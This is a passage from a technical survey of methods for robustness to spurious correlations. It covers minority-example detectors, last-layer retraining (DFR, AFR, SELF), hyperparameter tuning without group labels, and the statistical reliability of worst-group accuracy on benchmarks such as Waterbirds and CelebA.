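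Like JTT, the method depends on how long the first model is trained. It worked better on Waterbirds when that model was not fully trained. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) also uses a model from early in training. It clusters the model's outputs and samples examples according to cluster size.

### Detectors that do not depend on a stopping time

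Pezeshki and colleagues avoid early stopping by using a network's errors on examples it has not trained on. Their method, XRM, trains two networks on random halves of the data, so each example is new to one of them and neither can memorise the whole dataset.

XRM also makes the networks rely more on the shortcut. If a network confidently predicts the wrong label for an example it has not trained on, XRM may replace the example's label with that prediction. In a task with two classes, it does this with probability 2p − 1, where p is the network's confidence, so the probability is 80% at a confidence of 0.9 and zero at 0.5. The other network then trains on the changed label. After training, XRM flags every example for which either network's prediction differs from the original label.

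Combined with group DRO, XRM reached 88.1% on Waterbirds, 89.1% on CelebA, 72.1% on MultiNLI and 72.2% on CivilComments. The average was 80.4%, compared with 80.5% for group DRO with human group labels in the same experiments. XRM needs no group labels for tuning either, because it selects the networks for which the most labels changed.

Fazla and Hashemi use the first model's losses throughout training rather than at a single point. They repeatedly raise the weight of the examples that are easiest for this model, which strengthens its reliance on the shortcut. After every epoch, they record each example's loss, and they then cluster the loss curves into a high-loss and a low-loss set. They fill the final training set with high-loss examples first, then use any remaining places for low-loss examples chosen by how hard their core features are to learn.

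Standard training on this selection, which contained 10% of the Waterbirds images, reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%, averaged over three runs. Training on a random 10% reached 62.2%, and training on a group-balanced 10% chosen with the true group labels reached 92.7%. The method therefore achieves nearly all the benefit of subsampling by group on this dataset without group labels.

In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) looks for minority examples after the network has fitted the training data, when the loss no longer separates them from the majority. Kumar blurs each training image and flags it if the network's answer changes. Kumar reasons that blurring destroys the details a network uses to memorise an image, but does less damage to a rule shared by thousands of images.

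On Waterbirds, the answer changed for about 70% of the images in each minority group, but for only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Kumar then split each class into flagged and unflagged images and sampled the four resulting sets equally often. This raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when using the true groups.

These figures come from one dataset and one random seed, and Kumar did not vary the strength of the blur. They may also have another explanation. The blur removed fine detail but left coarse structure and colour, so it may have hidden the bird more than the background. A network that fell back on the background would then change its answer mainly on minority images, whether or not it had memorised them. If this explanation is right, the test could fail when the shortcut is a fine detail, such as a small metal token in an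 X-ray.

A different line of work uses the positions of examples in a network's feature space. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) flags examples that lie closer to another class's average than to their own class's. It rescales the features to remove what distinguishes flagged from unflagged examples, then trains a new classifier on equal numbers of both. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds averaged 91.1% over ten seeds. It was 74.0% when random sets replaced the flagged and unflagged ones for the rescaling, so the flags contain useful information.

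However, they learned the rescaling from validation images, and half of the Waterbirds validation images have a misleading background, so the result is weak evidence that the method works when minority examples are rare. The method also requires a strong shortcut. In their mathematical model, with a majority share of 95%, the spurious feature must be at least 1.05 times as large as the core feature. Otherwise, minority examples stay closer to their own class.

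*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar measure, the prototype margin, which is an example's similarity to the average of its own class minus its similarity to the average of the other class. The method splits the training set at the median margin, penalises the network for behaving differently on the two halves, and then refits the last layer on held-out data with group labels.

The full method reached 93.1% on Waterbirds, but the margins contributed little to this. In a comparison over three seeds, splitting by ordinary loss gave a final accuracy of 91.6%, and splitting by margin gave 90.3%. Switching off the penalty, so that the split had no effect on training, gave 90.7%. Refitting the last layer removed most of the differences between the versions.

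The published figures allow a rough comparison of how three of these detectors did on the 240 minority images in Waterbirds.

| Detector | Images flagged | Minority images among them | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT error set | 257 | 118 | 49% | 46% |
| Change of answer after blurring | 462 | 169 | 70% | 37% |
| Prototype margin below the median | 2,398 | about 230 | 96% | 10% |

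The methods used different networks and training settings, and they used the flagged images differently. The figures mainly show the trade-off between finding more minority images and flagging more majority ones. JTT's error set includes only half of the minority images, but its large upweighting factor, tuned with group labels, makes up for many of the omissions.

### When the intended feature is the easier one

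All these detectors rely on the first model learning the shortcut. Nam and colleagues showed that whether it does depends on which feature is easier to learn. They coloured handwritten digits so that colour and digit agreed in 99% of training images. A network trained to recognise the digit reached 50.3% accuracy on test images in which the two were unrelated, compared with 96.4% for a network trained on images with unrelated colours. When the task was to recognise the colour, the same correlation did no harm, and accuracy was 99.97%.

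If the first model has learned the core feature, its errors point to the wrong examples. Creager and colleagues showed this on a similar task by varying the share of training examples that were mislabelled. When more than 20% were mislabelled, colour predicted the label better than shape did, so the first model learned colour and environment inference worked well. When less than 10% were mislabelled, the first model learned shape, as intended, so standard training did well and environment inference failed.

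Pezeshki and colleagues built two tasks with statistically identical training data. In both, the digit's shape agreed with the label 75% of the time and its colour 85% of the time. The tasks differed only in whether shape or colour still predicted the label in testing.

| Intended feature | Standard training | XRM with group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 37% | 71% |
| Colour | 85% | 57% |

*Average test accuracy.*

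XRM performs much better when shape is the intended feature and much worse when colour is. The training data are the same in both cases, so no detector that uses only those data can determine which method to choose.

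## Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues introduced deep feature reweighting (DFR) in 2022. The method refits only a network's last layer, using extra examples with group labels. A few hundred of these examples can be enough to identify the feature the designer intended the network to use.

### The procedure

The early layers of a classification network turn an input x into a list of numbers h(x), called its features. A final linear layer turns the features into a score. With two classes, the score is

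f(x) = w · h(x) + b

and its sign is the prediction. The image network in most of these experiments, a ResNet-50, computes 2,048 features. DFR changes only w and b.

1. Train the whole network in the standard way, without weights or group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and compute h(x) for a held-out set of examples with group labels.
3. Keep every held-out example from the smallest group and an equal number of random examples from each of the other groups.
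4. Rescale each feature to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then fit a new last layer by logistic regression with a penalty on the weights.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random subsets, and average the ten last layers.

With labels of +1 and −1, each fit minimises

Σ ln(1 + e^(−y_i (w · h(x_i) + b))) + λ · Σ |w_j|

The second term is an L1 penalty, which sets many weights to exactly zero. The penalty matters because the held-out sets are small. The smallest group in the Waterbirds validation set has 133 images, so each fit uses 532 images to choose 2,048 weights. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy falls from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA. Averaging three fits also helps on CelebA, raising accuracy from about 85% to 88.6%.

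The penalty strength λ is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues choose it by fitting on half of the validation set and testing on the other half, then refit on the whole set.

### Evidence that the network had learned the core feature

DFR can succeed only if h(x) contains information about the core feature. To check whether it does, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on several versions of Waterbirds, then tested them on the same birds against a plain grey background.

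| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Backgrounds mixed evenly | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% on the matching background | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% on the matching background | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

*Worst-group test accuracy in percent.*

With the background removed, a network trained without any minority images came within 1.5 points of one trained only on grey backgrounds. It could recognise the birds, but on ordinary images the background influenced the score more than the bird did. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that an image's score was close to the sum of the scores for the bird and the background alone. The network therefore seems to process the two almost separately and combine them in the last layer, where DFR can change how much each one counts.

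Pretraining on ImageNet could explain much of this, so the Dominoes images are a harder test because the networks trained on them from scratch. Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether a logistic regression, fitted to these networks' features on group-balanced data, could recover the core feature in the bottom half of the image. They call this decoding. When the digit in the top half matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, decoding was almost as accurate as a network trained with the top half blacked out.

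When the correlation was 100%, the networks themselves scored 0% on the worst group. Decoding still worked well when the bottom half of the image was another handwritten digit or an item of clothing, but it failed when the bottom half was a photograph of a car or truck from the CIFAR-10 dataset.

A control experiment suggests that the successes at 100% correlation overstate what the networks had learned. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the top digit alone, then tried to decode the bottom half from their features. These networks had no reason to learn about the bottom half, yet decoding reached 92.5% accuracy for digits, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for vehicles. At 100% correlation, only the two-digit version clearly beat its control, with 99% accuracy. The features for clothing were probably just general-purpose shape detectors. At 95% and 99% correlation, decoding beat the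 control on all three versions, which is much better evidence that the networks had learned the core feature.

### Results on the four datasets

| Dataset | Standard training | Group DRO | DFR | Average accuracy, standard training | Average accuracy, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 91.4 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 77.7 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
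| CivilComments | 55.6 | 69.9 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

*Test accuracy in percent, as reported by Kirichenko and colleagues. The first three columns of figures are worst-group accuracy.*

DFR roughly matches group DRO on three datasets and trails it by three points on MultiNLI. It needs no group labels for the training set, but it trains on the validation set, which group DRO uses only for tuning. This is a considerable advantage on Waterbirds, where the validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set.

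Kirichenko and colleagues also fine-tuned a whole ImageNet-pretrained network on the balanced validation images, without using the training set. It reached 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA. So a good pretrained network and a few hundred balanced images are enough to get most of DFR's score on these two datasets, and training on the full dataset adds about four points.

### Why the examples must be new to the network

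When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer on a balanced part of the training set instead, worst-group accuracy was 90.2% on Waterbirds, 80.7% on CelebA, 71.5% on MultiNLI and 58.0% on CivilComments. The network had already fitted those examples, partly by memorising them, so their features differed from those of new examples in the same groups. A last layer fitted to memorised photos of blond men, for example, may misclassify new ones.

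They confirmed this by removing the minority groups from the first stage and using them only to refit the last layer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 80.7% to 89.0% on CelebA, where the minority group is blond men, and from 58.0% to 66.5% on CivilComments. It hardly changed on Waterbirds. When minority examples are scarce, saving them for the last layer can work better than including them in ordinary training.

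Nguyen and colleagues, who developed their last-layer version of group DRO at the same time, also refit the last layer on separate data. In one Waterbirds experiment, they set aside 30% of the training set for refitting and needed group labels only for that part.

The method of balancing the groups in the refit can matter as much as the choice of examples. When Kirichenko and colleagues drew each group equally often from the whole CelebA validation set, instead of subsampling, worst-group accuracy was only 67.7%, about 20 points lower than with subsampling. That version also lacked the penalty and the averaging, but neither accounts for a gap that large. Each of the 182 blond men appeared about 27 times per pass through the data, so the layer probably overfitted to them.

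### Features that are missing or mixed together

A new last layer cannot use information that the earlier layers do not provide. This limit applies to the car and truck images at total correlation and to Waterbirds without ImageNet pretraining, where 4,795 images are too few to learn good features from scratch. Without pretraining, DFR raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 6.9% to only 53.9%, but it reached 85.0% on CelebA, which has 34 times as many training images.

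Some shortcuts also come only partly from the last layer. ImageNet networks tend to classify objects by texture when texture and shape conflict. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of such a network on images with the original textures removed. The share of decisions based on shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, compared with 81.4% for a network trained from scratch on those images.

Retraining more of the network on the small balanced set does not solve the problem. On Waterbirds, retraining the last block of layers gave 90.7%, while retraining every layer from scratch gave 35.6%.

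Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, try to recover useful features that the network computes in earlier layers but discards before the last one. They join the features from all layers into one list and fit a linear classifier to it on balanced data, with a penalty that treats all the weights attached to a feature as a unit and so can remove whole features. They then keep the features with the largest weights and fit a new classifier to those alone.

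| Dataset | Last layer only | Features from all layers |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.0 | 88.6 |
| Waterbirds | 92.8 | 90.9 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 67.3 | 69.7 |

*Worst-group test accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.*

These gains are weak evidence that last-layer features are insufficient. On CelebA, the result with all layers is about the same as the 88.3% that Kirichenko and colleagues had already reached with the last layer alone. The improvement on HAM10000 is within the variation between runs. In addition, most of the selected features came from the later layers.

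In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined whether DFR stops a network from using a shortcut or only makes it use the shortcut less. They trained networks to tell benign from malignant skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign training images show a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, but none of the malignant ones do. To fill the missing group, Le and colleagues pasted patches onto some malignant images in the validation and test sets.

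| Group | Standard training | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

*Test accuracy in percent.*

Le and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8% on the group that was worst before retraining. But benign lesions without a patch then became the worst group, so worst-group accuracy, as usually defined, rose only to 77.7%.

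They then mapped which parts of the images activated individual units in the final feature layer. DFR had set 96% of the weights to zero, which removed units that responded mainly to patches. But some of the remaining units responded to the lesion in images without a patch and to the patch in images with one. Refitting the last layer changes the weight on such a unit but not what it responds to.

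Le and colleagues caution that these maps may be inaccurate and that other datasets may behave differently. Their accuracy figures also suggest that the patches did not cause the network's errors, since before retraining it was no less accurate on malignant images with a pasted patch than on those without one. It may have done badly on malignant images mainly because they were rare (1,914 of 16,359). DFR's balanced data would also correct for that rarity.

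The original DFR experiments provide clearer evidence of a remaining shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer of an ImageNet network on images of objects with random backgrounds. On test images of the same kind, the share the network classified according to the background fell only from 14.8% to 11.2%. DFR is therefore often enough for a high benchmark score, but it does not guarantee that the network ignores the spurious attribute.

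### Refitting with fewer labels

DFR still needs group labels for the held-out set. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, replace them with the first network's own errors. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) trains a network on a random 80% of the training set until it converges. It then refits the last layer on the other 20%, giving example i a weight proportional to

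β_y · e^(−γ · p_i)

Here p_i is the probability the first network gave to the correct label, β_y is one divided by the number of held-out examples with label y, and γ controls how strongly the weights depend on p_i. At γ = 0, the weights only balance the classes. At γ = 4.4, an example with p_i = 0.1 has 34 times the weight of one with p_i = 0.9 in the same class.

Unlike JTT, AFR does not need to stop training its first model early, because a network that has fitted every training image still makes many errors on new minority images. On Waterbirds with γ = 4.4, the two minority groups received 46% of the total weight, although they make up 5% of the data.

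These weights put a lot of emphasis on few examples, since a fifth of the training set contains only about 48 minority images. AFR therefore adds a penalty for moving the last layer away from its original values:

λ · ‖φ − φ̂‖²

where φ is the new layer and φ̂ the old one. The refit takes less than a minute once the features are stored. Qiu and colleagues report better results on Waterbirds and MultiNLI than earlier methods that train without group labels. But they tune γ and λ on validation data with group labels, so AFR does not remove the need for such labels entirely.

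LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, tried balancing only the classes in the held-out set. They also proposed selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), which compares the finished network with a copy from earlier in training and adjusts the existing last layer on held-out examples where the two disagree. Only those examples need class labels, so SELF uses less than 3% of the held-out class labels, in some cases as few as 20 labels.

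| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced training, no refit | 81.9 | 67.2 | 61.4 | 69.2 |
| Class-balanced refit | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
| SELF | 93.0 | 83.9 | 79.1 | 70.7 |
| DFR | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |

*Worst-group test accuracy in percent, as reported by LaBonte and colleagues in 2023. CivilComments is the four-group version, so these figures are not comparable with the 70.1% above.*

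The class-balanced refit reached 94% of DFR's worst-group accuracy on average across the four datasets. SELF reached about 98%, although it also used group labels to choose its settings.

LaBonte and colleagues also split the training data in two, trained a network on one part and refitted its last layer on the other with balanced classes. This method, which they called a "free lunch", needed no additional labels and improved worst-group accuracy by up to 17% over class-balanced training on all the data. They could not explain the gain, since both parts had the same group imbalance.

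### Testing explanations for the free lunch

In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested a two-part explanation for why refitting the last layer on held-out data helps, and rejected both parts. The first part was neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples in a class converge on the class average. Majority examples dominate that average, so a last layer trained on collapsed features might ignore how minority examples differ. Features of held-out examples do not collapse, so refitting on them would avoid the problem. The second part was that the refit might then converge to a maximum-margin classifier, which in some settings has good worst-group accuracy.

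To measure collapse, Hill and colleagues used

NC_1 = (1/K) · tr(Σ_W · Σ_B⁺)

where K is the number of classes, Σ_W describes the spread of features within classes, Σ_B describes the spread between class averages, and Σ_B⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of Σ_B. Complete collapse would make NC_1 zero. The exact calculation for Waterbirds would need about 150 gigabytes of memory, so they estimated the trace from random vectors, which takes about two megabytes.

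NC_1 fell in the first few epochs, then stayed roughly level on all four datasets, even when training ran more than three times as long as usual. Its values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other. Neural collapse therefore cannot explain the results of networks trained for the usual time.

The experiments did not support the margin explanation either. The refitted layer had still not converged to the maximum-margin classifier after ten times the usual number of steps. The smallest margin in a held-out group also predicted that group's test accuracy poorly, with correlations of about 0.28 on Waterbirds, 0.46 to 0.53 on CelebA and close to zero on CivilComments. These are rough estimates because they come from only three random seeds.

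The surviving explanation is that refitting the last layer helps when the held-out data have better group balance than the training data. Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 separately in the training and held-out data, keeping the classes balanced and the amount of data fixed. They compared each refitted network with one trained on both datasets in a single stage. Refitting gave significant gains only when the held-out ratio was higher than the training ratio, and it did harm when the held-out ratio was lower.

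On Waterbirds and CivilComments, they also report correlations above 0.9 between worst-group accuracy with and without a refit. But they calculated these separately for each held-out ratio, so the correlations seem to show mainly that a better first network gives a better refitted one. The comparison of ratios is more direct evidence for their explanation.

The same pattern appeared with the datasets' natural group proportions. Without any balancing, refitting the last layer either lowered worst-group accuracy or left it within one standard deviation of standard training. On MultiNLI, whose classes are already balanced, standard training beat every version of the refit.

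This explains most of the improvement achieved without group labels. On Waterbirds, the 2023 experiments retrained the last layer on validation images, half of which have a misleading background, so balancing the classes also balanced the groups. On CelebA and CivilComments, the comparison networks were trained with class-balanced sampling, which can lower worst-group accuracy over a long training run. Retraining the last layer largely reversed the loss caused by that sampling. AFR fits the same explanation, since its weights make the groups more equal without group labels.

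Refitting the last layer is still a useful repair that takes little compute. Hill and colleagues found that a class-balanced refit could match the best class-balanced training on the full dataset, even when the network was first trained with a worse balancing method. In three of the many combinations they tried, the refit beat every single-stage network by at least one standard deviation, though this could be chance. They don't explain why standard training learns core features at all, or exactly how a better-balanced refit shifts weight towards them.

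### Choosing the weights for a refit

If the held-out set is too small to discard anything, the alternative to subsampling is to weight the loss. Stromberg and colleagues derived their formula for the best class weight with such a refit in mind. In terms of counts instead of proportions, it simplifies to

w = (n_maj − d/2) / (n_min − d/2)

where n_maj and n_min are the numbers of held-out examples in the two classes and d is the number of features. The earlier example corresponds to 80 majority examples, 20 minority examples and 20 features, which gives 70/10 = 7, compared with the usual ratio of 80/20 = 4.

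Stromberg and colleagues first reduce the fitting problem for large random datasets to four equations. The part that determines the weight can be understood through leverage, which measures how strongly an example pulls the fitted model towards itself. If an example has leverage h, its error is 1 − h times what it would be if the model had been fitted without it. Increasing an example's weight raises its leverage and so shrinks its error, which partly offsets the added weight.

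In their model, the two classes have equal error rates when the offset b is zero. With a squared loss, this requires the weighted errors of the two classes to cancel:

w · n_min · (1 − h_min) = n_maj · (1 − h_maj)

The examples' leverages add up to d, the number of weights in the layer. An example's weight multiplied by 1 − h is also proportional to its leverage h, so when the errors cancel, each class has half the total leverage. This gives h_min = d/(2n_min) and h_maj = d/(2n_maj), and substituting these into the equation gives the formula.

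In the example, the leverages are 0.5 for the minority and 0.125 for the majority, and both sides equal 70. The formula fails when there are d/2 or fewer minority examples because their leverage would have to reach 1, which no finite weight can achieve.

Real networks have many redundant features, so Stromberg and colleagues replaced d with the number of independent directions that account for 99% of the variation in the features. This number was only 3 for a network that recognised straight hair in CelebA and 2 for one that distinguished aeroplanes from trucks. With 20 held-out examples, the formula gives a weight of about 5.3 for straight hair, compared with the usual ratio of 3.8. For aeroplanes, which made up 9% of the data, it gives about 21, compared with the usual 10. The larger weights lowered the error on the worse class in both tests.

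With 1,000 CelebA examples, the formula and the usual ratio give almost the same weight, but neither gave the best result. Stromberg and colleagues suspect this is because the validation and test images differ slightly. They derive the best weight only for two classes without a spurious attribute, so anyone retraining the last layer on the four Waterbirds groups would still have to find the group weights by trial and error.

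## Choosing settings and reading the scores

Most methods that train without group labels still need them to choose settings such as the upweighting factor, the penalty and the stopping time. The usual procedure is to train many versions of a model and keep the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels for those data. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses this procedure for every method it compares, including those designed to work without group labels.

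### Tuning without group labels

Liu and colleagues measured how much three group robustness methods depend on the way their settings are chosen. They chose the settings once by average validation accuracy and once by worst-group validation accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
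| CVaR DRO | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| JTT | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

*Worst-group test accuracy in percent.*

All three did worse when tuned for average accuracy than standard training did when tuned for the worst group (72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA). Tuning for the average typically selected weaker penalties and longer training, the conditions under which example weights lose their effect.

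Idrissi and colleagues found the same dependence on validation group labels in every method they tried. Without these labels, worst-group accuracy averaged over four datasets fell by 10.4 points for group subsampling, 14.9 for group DRO, 15.6 for standard training, 19.7 for JTT and 24.4 for class subsampling. Group labels helped more in tuning than in training. Standard training with group labels used only for tuning averaged 73.5%, while group DRO with them used only for training averaged 65.6%.

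As a substitute, *Change is Hard* proposes choosing settings by worst-class accuracy, which requires only class labels. Across more than 10,000 models and 12 datasets, this lowered worst-group accuracy by less than two points on average. In a separate test of stopping times on six datasets, the rule came within 1.8 points of the best possible choice, while stopping at the highest average accuracy fell 15.0 points short.

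Much of this success probably comes from class imbalance, which affects four of those six datasets. Only MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs taken indoors or outdoors, has a spurious correlation as its sole problem. There, selecting by worst-class accuracy fell 1.5 points short and selecting by average accuracy fell 1.9 short, so the choice of rule hardly mattered. A small average loss can also erase a method's advantage. With no group labels, JTT averaged 60.1% over the 12 datasets, compared with 59.9% for standard training.

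### How many labels are enough

The labelled validation set can be small. When Liu and colleagues cut the Waterbirds validation set from 1,199 images to 119, JTT still reached 86.9%, but it fell to 76.0% with about 60 images. On CelebA, 993 labelled images gave 82.2%, slightly more than the full set gave.

A random tenth of the Waterbirds validation set contains only about 13 waterbirds on land, so misclassifying one more of them lowers the group's measured accuracy by almost eight points. Tuning on so few images probably works because bad settings score much more than eight points below good ones.

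Tuning for the worst-group loss does not always reduce it. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) describes an experiment with groups constructed so that the model with the lowest total loss was not the one with the lowest worst-group loss. Tuning for the worst-group loss reduced it when each run had 26,000 training examples. With 260, the estimate of the worst-group loss was so noisy that tuning for it could produce a higher worst-group loss than tuning for the total loss.

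Having many groups causes a similar problem. *Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre et al., 2025) redrew photographs in different artistic styles and paired each class with one style. Eight classes and eight styles gave 64 groups, one for each combination. On pictures of textures, group subsampling reached slightly higher worst-group accuracy when it was tuned by average accuracy than when it was tuned by worst-group accuracy. Whenever there were at least four classes and four styles, tuning by the mean accuracy of the three worst groups did better than tuning by the accuracy of the single worst group.

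Methods that refit the last layer often use the labelled validation set as training data too. Wang and colleagues, who developed ProME, compared refitting on balanced validation data with refitting on balanced training data. Refitting on validation data scored 18.7 points higher on Waterbirds but only 1.8 points higher on CelebA. They link this difference to the size of the smallest training group, which has 56 images in Waterbirds and 1,387 in CelebA. But Kirichenko and colleagues had found a larger gap on CelebA (7.6 points) than on Waterbirds (2.7 points), so group size cannot be the whole explanation.

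### Five baselines for one dataset

A method's claimed gain over standard training also depends on how well the researchers tuned standard training. In the papers below, the worst-group accuracy of standard training on Waterbirds ranges from 60.0% to 85.5%.

| Source | Standard training | Group DRO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues (2019), ordinary settings | 60.0 | 76.9 | 16.9 |
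| Sagawa and colleagues (2019), tuned settings | 63.7 | 91.4 | 27.7 |
| Liu and colleagues | 72.6 | 91.4 | 18.8 |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | 74.9 | 91.4 | 16.5 |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5 | 87.1 | 1.6 |

*Worst-group test accuracy in percent.*

Three papers report 91.4% for group DRO, so the later two probably copied it from the first. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, from 2026, still uses low baselines, listing 62.6% for standard training and 90.6% for group DRO.

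Stopping time and regularisation explain part of the spread, since they moved standard training between 6.7% and 60.0% in the 2019 experiments.

The size of the search matters as well. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings and could stop each one at any of up to 360 epochs. The best combination for standard training used batches of four images and stopped after about 257 epochs. The five best combinations for standard training spanned 6.2 points (79.4% to 85.6%), compared with at most 2.2 points for the methods that train with group labels. A smaller search would therefore have lowered standard training's score the most. *Change is Hard*, which chose among 16 combinations without group labels, reports 69.1% for standard training, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points over three runs.

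A better-tuned baseline removes most of JTT's advantage. Averaged over the four datasets, JTT beat standard training by 16.2 points in the original paper but by only 0.6 points in Idrissi and colleagues' comparison. Their search may have been somewhat unfair to JTT because it gave both methods 50 tries, although JTT has six settings to tune and standard training has four. Even so, a gain over a lightly tuned baseline is weak evidence for the method.

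The 85.5% figure also depends on group labels, which were used to choose the settings and the epoch, so someone who ignored groups would not get it. Good tuning does not always fix standard training, either. In text experiments by Tan and colleagues, the link between source and label reversed between training and testing. No stopping time brought standard training's accuracy after the reversal close to its accuracy before, even when they used the reversed data to look for the best one.

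### Sampling error

Worst-group accuracy usually rests on a small number of test examples. If a model's true accuracy on a group is p and the group has n test examples, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The smallest groups in the Waterbirds test set have 642 images each. For CelebA, Mussard and colleagues count 1,749 blond men in the whole dataset. Subtracting 1,387 for training and 182 for validation leaves 180 for testing.

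| Group | Images | Standard error at 90% accuracy | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land, test | 642 | 1.2 points | ±2.3 |
| Blond men, test | 180 | 2.2 points | ±4.4 |
| Waterbirds on land, validation | 133 | 2.6 points | ±5.1 |
| Waterbirds on land, a tenth of validation | 13 | 8.3 points | ±16 |

On CelebA, one photograph of a blond man changes the score by 0.56 points, so the difference between group DRO at 88.9% and DFR at 88.3% is about one photograph. On Waterbirds, the 2026 optimal transport method scored 90.9% and its two closest competitors scored 91.0% and 90.7%, a range of about two images in a group of 642.

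The margins printed beside such scores, often a few tenths of a point, normally come from training the model several times and testing it on the same images each time. They therefore measure the randomness of training but not the randomness in which images were chosen for the test set. Two methods tested on the same images tend to fail on the same hard cases, so they can be compared more precisely using results for each image than using the scores in the table.

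Measured worst-group accuracy is biased downward because it is the minimum of several noisy measurements. Suppose a model is exactly 90% accurate on each of 64 groups, and each group has 50 test images. The lowest measured accuracy would still average about 79% by chance. A worst-group score from a benchmark with many small groups is therefore not comparable with one from a benchmark with four large groups, and part of any drop in the score as the number of groups grows comes from this bias.

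### The cost in average accuracy

Methods that raise worst-group accuracy usually lower average accuracy. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports that group DRO's average accuracy was lower than standard training's by 4.6 points on Waterbirds, 2.3 on CelebA and 2.2 on CivilComments.

When the core feature is hard to detect, ignoring the spurious one unavoidably lowers accuracy on data that resemble the training set. If a bird is too blurred to recognise, for example, the background is still good evidence of its type. The loss in accuracy is worth accepting if the correlation may change or if errors on the rare group are especially harmful.

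Past a certain point, though, giving up more average accuracy doesn't improve worst-group accuracy. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) describes a method with a setting that controls how large a margin minority groups get. As the setting increased, average accuracy fell steadily on Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift, while worst-group accuracy generally peaked in the middle of the range.

Average accuracy also doesn't show a loss of precision, the share of examples given a particular label that are labeled correctly. *Change is Hard* finds a strong negative correlation between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision, and warns about this particularly for medical diagnosis.

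In CelebA, for example, only 2% of the men in the training set are blond. Liu and colleagues' standard model recognised 47.2% of blond men and 99.3% of other men, so at the training proportions about 58% of the men it labelled blond would be blond. A model with 90% accuracy on both groups would have a far better worst-group score, but that share would fall to about 16%. There are so many more men who are not blond that a 10% error rate among them would produce most of the "blond" labels.

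### Groups nobody named

Worst-group accuracy covers only the groups that someone has defined. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that even a small labelled validation set requires knowing which spurious correlations to look for. No method can avoid this requirement using the training data alone. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains that two causal structures can produce identical training data but differ in which feature will remain reliable.

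Worst-group accuracy depends on how the groups are defined, even when the attribute is known. Tan and colleagues found that it changed almost linearly as they varied the correlation between source and label in the test data. If their groups were combinations of source and label, changing the proportions should have left each group's accuracy about the same, so they seem to have treated each source as one group. By that measure, a classifier that used only the source would score 80% on data like the training set and 20% after the reversal. If the four combinations of source and label were the groups, it would score 0% both times, which would reveal the shortcut before deployment.

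### Several shortcuts at once

Suppressing one shortcut can make a model worse on some images if another shortcut remains. Alavi analyses this in a linear model in which each cue, core or spurious, agrees with the label with probability u and has strength ln(u/(1 − u)). The classifier is correct if the strengths of the cues that point to the right label add up to more than the strengths of those that point to the wrong one.

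Suppose the core feature agrees with the label 90% of the time, which gives it a strength of 2.20. A background and an accompanying object each agree with the label 95% of the time, which gives each a strength of 2.94. The table shows the totals for images in which the core feature agrees with the label. "Removed" means that the cue is no longer correlated with the label in the training images.

| Background | Object | Both shortcuts present | Object shortcut removed | Both removed |
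|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Helpful | 8.09 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| Helpful | Misleading | 2.20 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| Misleading | Helpful | 2.20 | −0.75 | 2.20 |
| Misleading | Misleading | −3.69 | −0.75 | 2.20 |

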